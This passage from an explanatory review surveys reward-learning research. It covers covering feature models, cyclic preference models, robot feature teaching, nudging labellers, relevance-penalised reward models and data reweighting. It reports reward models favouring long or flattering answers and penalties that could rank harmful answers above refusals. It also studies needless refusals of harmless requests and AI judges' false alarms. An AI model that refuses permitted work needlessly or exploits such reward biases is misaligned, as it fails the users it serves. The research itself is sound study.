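Nobody has a full list of the features that evaluators care about, so Lang and Forré require only that the learner's model *cover* the true one. This means that for any values the evaluator might have, some setting of the learner's model gives every behaviour the same worth, and every observation the same score, as the true model does. Lang and Forré prove that if the scores are also varied enough to leave no ambiguity under the learner's model, any setting that reproduces them gives every behaviour its correct worth.

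For example, the evaluator may think only of "insecure code", while the learner distinguishes injection flaws from memory errors. The learner's model covers hers because it can give both the same value. But if she has only ever noticed injection flaws, the learner can't tell how she values memory errors, whereas a learner that used her own category could.

Extra assumptions can remove such ambiguity. In one of Lang and Forré's examples, a hand should press a button on a two-by-two grid, and the evaluator sees the grid only from below. A learner that treats mirror-image positions as unrelated could reward a press in one and punish it in the other while still fitting all of the evaluator's scores. If the learner assumes that mirror images have equal value, the scores determine the reward.

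Lang and Forré suggest building a covering model in practice by using the internal representations of a large AI model as the features. A developer would train a linear scorer to predict evaluators' scores from a representation of what they believed, then apply it to a representation of what happened. If the evaluators lacked some information, such as part of a log, the developer could withhold the same information during training and supply it afterwards. If they saw everything but misunderstood it, the developer could prompt the model to think like a typical evaluator, or use an earlier, less capable version of it.

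Lang and Forré call the imitation of beliefs the most speculative part of their proposal, and they ran no experiments. A model that can predict what someone would say may not represent the world as that person does. The guarantee also fails for comparisons. All three programs in the table work, so a learner can infer from comparing them that an obvious flaw subtracts 5, but not that working adds 2, and it wouldn't know whether a program that doesn't run is worse. The case of missing information looks easiest to test. Experimenters could plant flaws in a part of a log that labellers don't see, and check whether withholding that part from the reward model during training improves its scores on the full log.

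### Preferences that form a circle

The three-group panel needs a different correction because its labellers have no false beliefs. Reward models that predict a mean and a spread for each answer can show that the panel disagrees, but they can't represent its circular majorities.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, add a second term to the Bradley-Terry model. In the simplest version, every answer gets a reward r and a position on a circle. The log-odds of preferring A to B are

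r(A) − r(B) + k × sin(angle from A to B)

where k sets the strength of the circular part and can vary with the prompt. If the panel's three answers have equal rewards and sit 120 degrees apart, and k is 0.8, the log-odds for each pair are 0.8 × 0.87, or 0.69. This corresponds to the true two-thirds majority, and comparing one pair more often no longer changes the fit.

The rewards alone can still mislead. If A, B and C are at 0, 90 and 180 degrees, with k at 1.04 and rewards of 0, 0.35 and 0.69, the model makes exactly the same predictions, but a developer looking only at the rewards would think C was the favourite. Huang and colleagues exclude this case from their theory by assuming that the positions average to the centre of the circle, but in a trained model they checked, the average was well away from the centre.

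Circular preferences also leave no best answer to train towards. Huang and colleagues therefore train the main model towards a mix of answers that no alternative beats more than half the time. For the panel, the model would give A, B and C equally often.

In a test with artificial preferences, three answers beat one another in a cycle (A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A), and a fourth beat all three. The new model learned both patterns and became more accurate than an earlier model of cyclic preferences that had no separate reward term. The gains were small on RewardBench 2, an ordinary benchmark where a reward model has to pick the best of four answers. The new model scored 57.6 per cent with 2 billion parameters and 71.0 per cent with 8 billion, compared with 56.4 and 70.1 per cent for the best rivals.

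It isn't clear that these gains came from representing circular preferences. A model doesn't need to predict them to pick the best of four answers. When the researchers removed one of the design's constraints from a larger version of the 8-billion-parameter model, it scored 71.3 per cent, more than any version of the full design. They also stress an improvement from 73.53 to 74.51 per cent on questions with several equally good answers, but these percentages are consistent with a set of 102 questions, in which case the difference would be one question.

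### Teaching a missing feature

Bobu and colleagues' robot learned less from pushes it couldn't explain, but it still couldn't work out what the person wanted. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) lets the person teach the missing feature directly, by guiding the arm from a place where the feature is strong to one where it is absent. To teach distance from the table, someone would start with the cup held high and lower it. If the robot records 20 positions along the way, that one movement shows which position ranks higher on the feature in each of 190 pairs. The robot then adds the learned feature to its list and updates its reward.

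In experiments with a real robot arm and with users in a simulation, this method needed less data than learning a reward from full demonstrations with a neural network, and the reward it learned generalised better. In a follow-up, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), participants taught good features and found the method intuitive.

Feature teaching takes work. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) used ten movements to teach each missing feature. In its tests with a simulated person, a method that combined several kinds of feedback did better than feature teaching whenever a feature was missing.

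The person also has to know which feature the robot is missing and be able to demonstrate it separately from everything else, which is easier for height than for tact. A language reward model might learn tact from a series of rewrites that become steadily ruder, but it would first need some way to detect that a feature is missing. These studies tested only robots.

### Changing how people answer

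Developers can also keep the feedback model and persuade people to give feedback that fits it. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, participants all learned the same points system and compared short stretches of a vehicle's route across a grid. One feedback model assumes that people prefer the stretch that earns more points, and another assumes that they prefer the stretch with better decisions. The models predict different choices when the vehicle takes a detour to pick up a coin in one stretch and heads straight for a distant goal worth 50 points in the other.

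The researchers tried to move people towards one model or the other by displaying the relevant totals, training people to calculate them, or changing only the wording of the question. Each comparison in the table is with people who did not get the intervention.

| Intervention | Target | People with / without it | Answers fit the target better? | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Totals on screen | Points | 39 / 42 | Yes | Better |
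| Totals on screen | Decisions | 43 / 42 | Yes | Better |
| Training | Points | 10 / 10 | Yes | Worse |
| Training | Decisions | 10 / 10 | Yes | Better |
| Training, then a new game | Points | 10 / 10 | Yes | Better |
| Training, then a new game | Decisions | 10 / 10 | No | Better |
| New question | Points | 9 / 9 | Yes, slightly | Better |
| New question | Decisions | 9 / 9 | Not significantly | Better |

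Displaying the totals requires knowing the true reward, so in practice developers could use only the other two interventions. The third row shows that feedback can fit the assumed model better and still produce a worse reward. The researchers attribute this to a weakness of the points model, which can make different rewards hard to tell apart.

Training people to judge decisions didn't carry over to a new game, probably because the calculations tired them. These participants reported more trouble concentrating than those trained to count points. But untrained people followed the decisions model more closely than trained people followed the points model. It may therefore be easier to use a feedback model that matches how people already judge than to train them to judge differently.

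Small changes in wording can have unintended effects. In a version of the game with random outcomes, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to get people to consider where each path was likely to lead. The question moved them significantly towards judging decisions instead.

Training people might also stop them from expressing what the feedback model can't represent. If developers tell labellers to judge only accuracy, someone who finds an accurate answer cruel has no way to say so. The labels then fit the model better because they leave out the objection. These experiments couldn't detect this, because the points system defined what everyone was supposed to want. The paper acknowledges that how people are asked affects which parts of their wishes a learner can infer, and suggests collecting answers under several feedback models. For example, asking about points shows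 that winning a lottery is better than losing it, while asking about decisions shows that buying the ticket was a mistake.

Developers could check for suppressed objections by leaving a random share of labellers untrained and comparing their answers with those of the rest. The paper also notes that its feedback models hardly differ when people judge single answers, as most people who label language model outputs do, so the results may matter more for long tasks.

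### Tying the score to the question

*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a decoder to make reward models rely more on the prompt. The decoder reads an answer and predicts a numerical representation of the prompt. The squared distance between the predicted and actual representations measures how badly the answer matches the prompt. The researchers trained the decoder on 20,000 prompts with four answers each. The answers to one prompt differ in style but share a topic, so the decoder learns mainly from the topic.

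When the researchers rewrote answers to be longer or more flattering, the decoder found the original closer to the prompt 87.7 per cent of the time. It was no better than chance at telling the answers people preferred from those they rejected, so it measures relevance and not quality. Lu and colleagues then added the mismatch to the Bradley-Terry loss in such a way that, in the ideal case,

new reward = ordinary reward − k × mismatch

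The 9-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.22 to 86.83 per cent. Most of the gain came from reasoning, where accuracy rose from 82.9 to 89.9 per cent, and from difficult chats, where it rose from 63.4 to 68.9. The 2-billion-parameter model's overall accuracy rose from 72.5 to 74.5 per cent, but a rival method that adds artificial training examples reached 75.5. In a separate test, the larger model correctly chose a long answer that stayed on topic over one that drifted off it 64 per cent of the time, up from 50.

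Accuracy on safety questions fell from 89.7 to 88.2 per cent for the larger model and from 83.2 to 79.1 for the smaller one. A refusal may contain little about the request, so it can look irrelevant even when it is the right answer.

The formula also shows that labels can't correct this error. Suppose 90 per cent of labellers prefer a refusal to a harmful answer, which gives an ordinary reward gap of 2.2 in the refusal's favour. If the refusal's mismatch penalty is larger by 3, the final gap is −0.8 and the harmful answer scores higher. More labels would only make the estimate of 2.2 more precise. Lu and colleagues reduce the problem by turning off the penalty in training when the preferred answer looks much less relevant than the other, which affects about 7 per cent of pairs. They also warn that their method may reward answers that are relevant but false.

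### Reweighting the training data

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) tried to correct a reward model's bias toward long, heavily formatted answers by changing how much each training pair counts. They measured the bias with a benchmark called RM-Bench. On its Easy questions, the better answer is more elaborate. On Normal questions, both answers have the same style, and on Hard questions, the worse answer is more elaborate. Their 9-billion-parameter model got 87.6 per cent of Easy questions right but only 42.4 per cent of Hard ones.

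The researchers sampled many slightly altered copies of the trained model. For each of 74,508 training pairs, they measured whether copies that fitted the pair better also did better on Easy or Hard questions, to estimate the effect of giving that pair more weight. They then calculated the smallest change in the pairs' weights that should make the model worse on Easy questions and better on Hard ones, and retrained the model with the new weights. If a pair's weight came out negative, they swapped its labels, so the model learned the opposite of the recorded preference.

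The table gives accuracy in per cent. The simple target covered all subjects together, while the detailed target had separate aims for chat, code, mathematics and two kinds of safety question. The last column covers Easy questions in which the model should prefer answering a harmless request to refusing it.

| Training | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 | Harmless requests |
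|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 | 96.3 |
| Simple target | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 | 52.2 |
| Detailed target | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 | 94.6 |

With the simple target, the model gained 14.2 points on Hard questions and lost 14.0 on Easy ones. Some loss on Easy questions is desirable, because the original model got many of them right for the wrong reason. On chat questions, Easy and Hard accuracy became almost equal, at 65.5 and 65.9 per cent, as they would if style no longer mattered. On code, accuracy on Hard questions stayed near 29 per cent.

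The drop on harmless requests was a real failure, and Wang and colleagues traced much of it to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected answer was a short refusal and the preferred one was at least twice as long. The method had given these pairs an average weight of only 0.27 and swapped the labels of 27 per cent of them. These pairs reflected a valid objection to needless refusals, but the method had largely discounted it along with the preference for longer answers. When the researchers restored the pairs to full weight, the drop on harmless requests shrank from 44.1 to 13.3 points, and the gain on Hard questions remained.

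The detailed target avoided this failure but lowered the RewardBench 2 score more than the simple target did. It also swapped the labels of 18.1 per cent of all pairs, about 13,500, compared with 5.3 per cent for the simple target. Some of those labels may have been wrong, but the calculation only estimates how each pair affects the benchmark, not whether its label is correct.

The researchers used RM-Bench both to set the target and to measure success, and they consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings, so neither is a fully independent test. Calculating the weights took about 2,000 hours on high-end graphics processors. The same weights worked about as well on smaller and larger models of the same family, but raised Hard accuracy by only 2.8 points on a model from another family. The method also needs a benchmark for the bias, so developers must already know the bias exists.

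### Deciding which objections to accept

Developers who use any of these methods have to decide which feedback to trust. A belief model can help them identify approval based on a mistake, but if the model is wrong, it can lead them to dismiss a valid complaint as a misunderstanding. Making an overseer more responsive to contradictory feedback can instead lead it to accept feedback that is mistaken. For example, the warning that led AI judges to question an incomplete record also brought back their false alarms.

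Suppose an overseer gives 1,000 verdicts, of which 20 are wrong. A reviewer objects to 80 per cent of the wrong verdicts and 3 per cent of the right ones. If the overseer reverses every verdict the reviewer objects to, it corrects 16 errors but introduces about 29 new ones, and ends up with 33 wrong verdicts instead of 20. If it reverses a verdict only when two independent reviewers object, it corrects about 13 errors and introduces about one, leaving 8 wrong verdicts.

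The second rule works only if the reviewers' mistakes are independent. Two reviewers who share a misconception will object to the same correct verdicts, and someone who controls two accounts can overturn any verdict. Requiring more objections makes manipulation harder, but it also prevents a lone expert who notices something everyone else missed from overturning a verdict. Developers can partly avoid this tradeoff by checking disputed verdicts against evidence that the objectors don't control, such as a source document or a program's test results. Such evidence may not exist for questions of taste or values.
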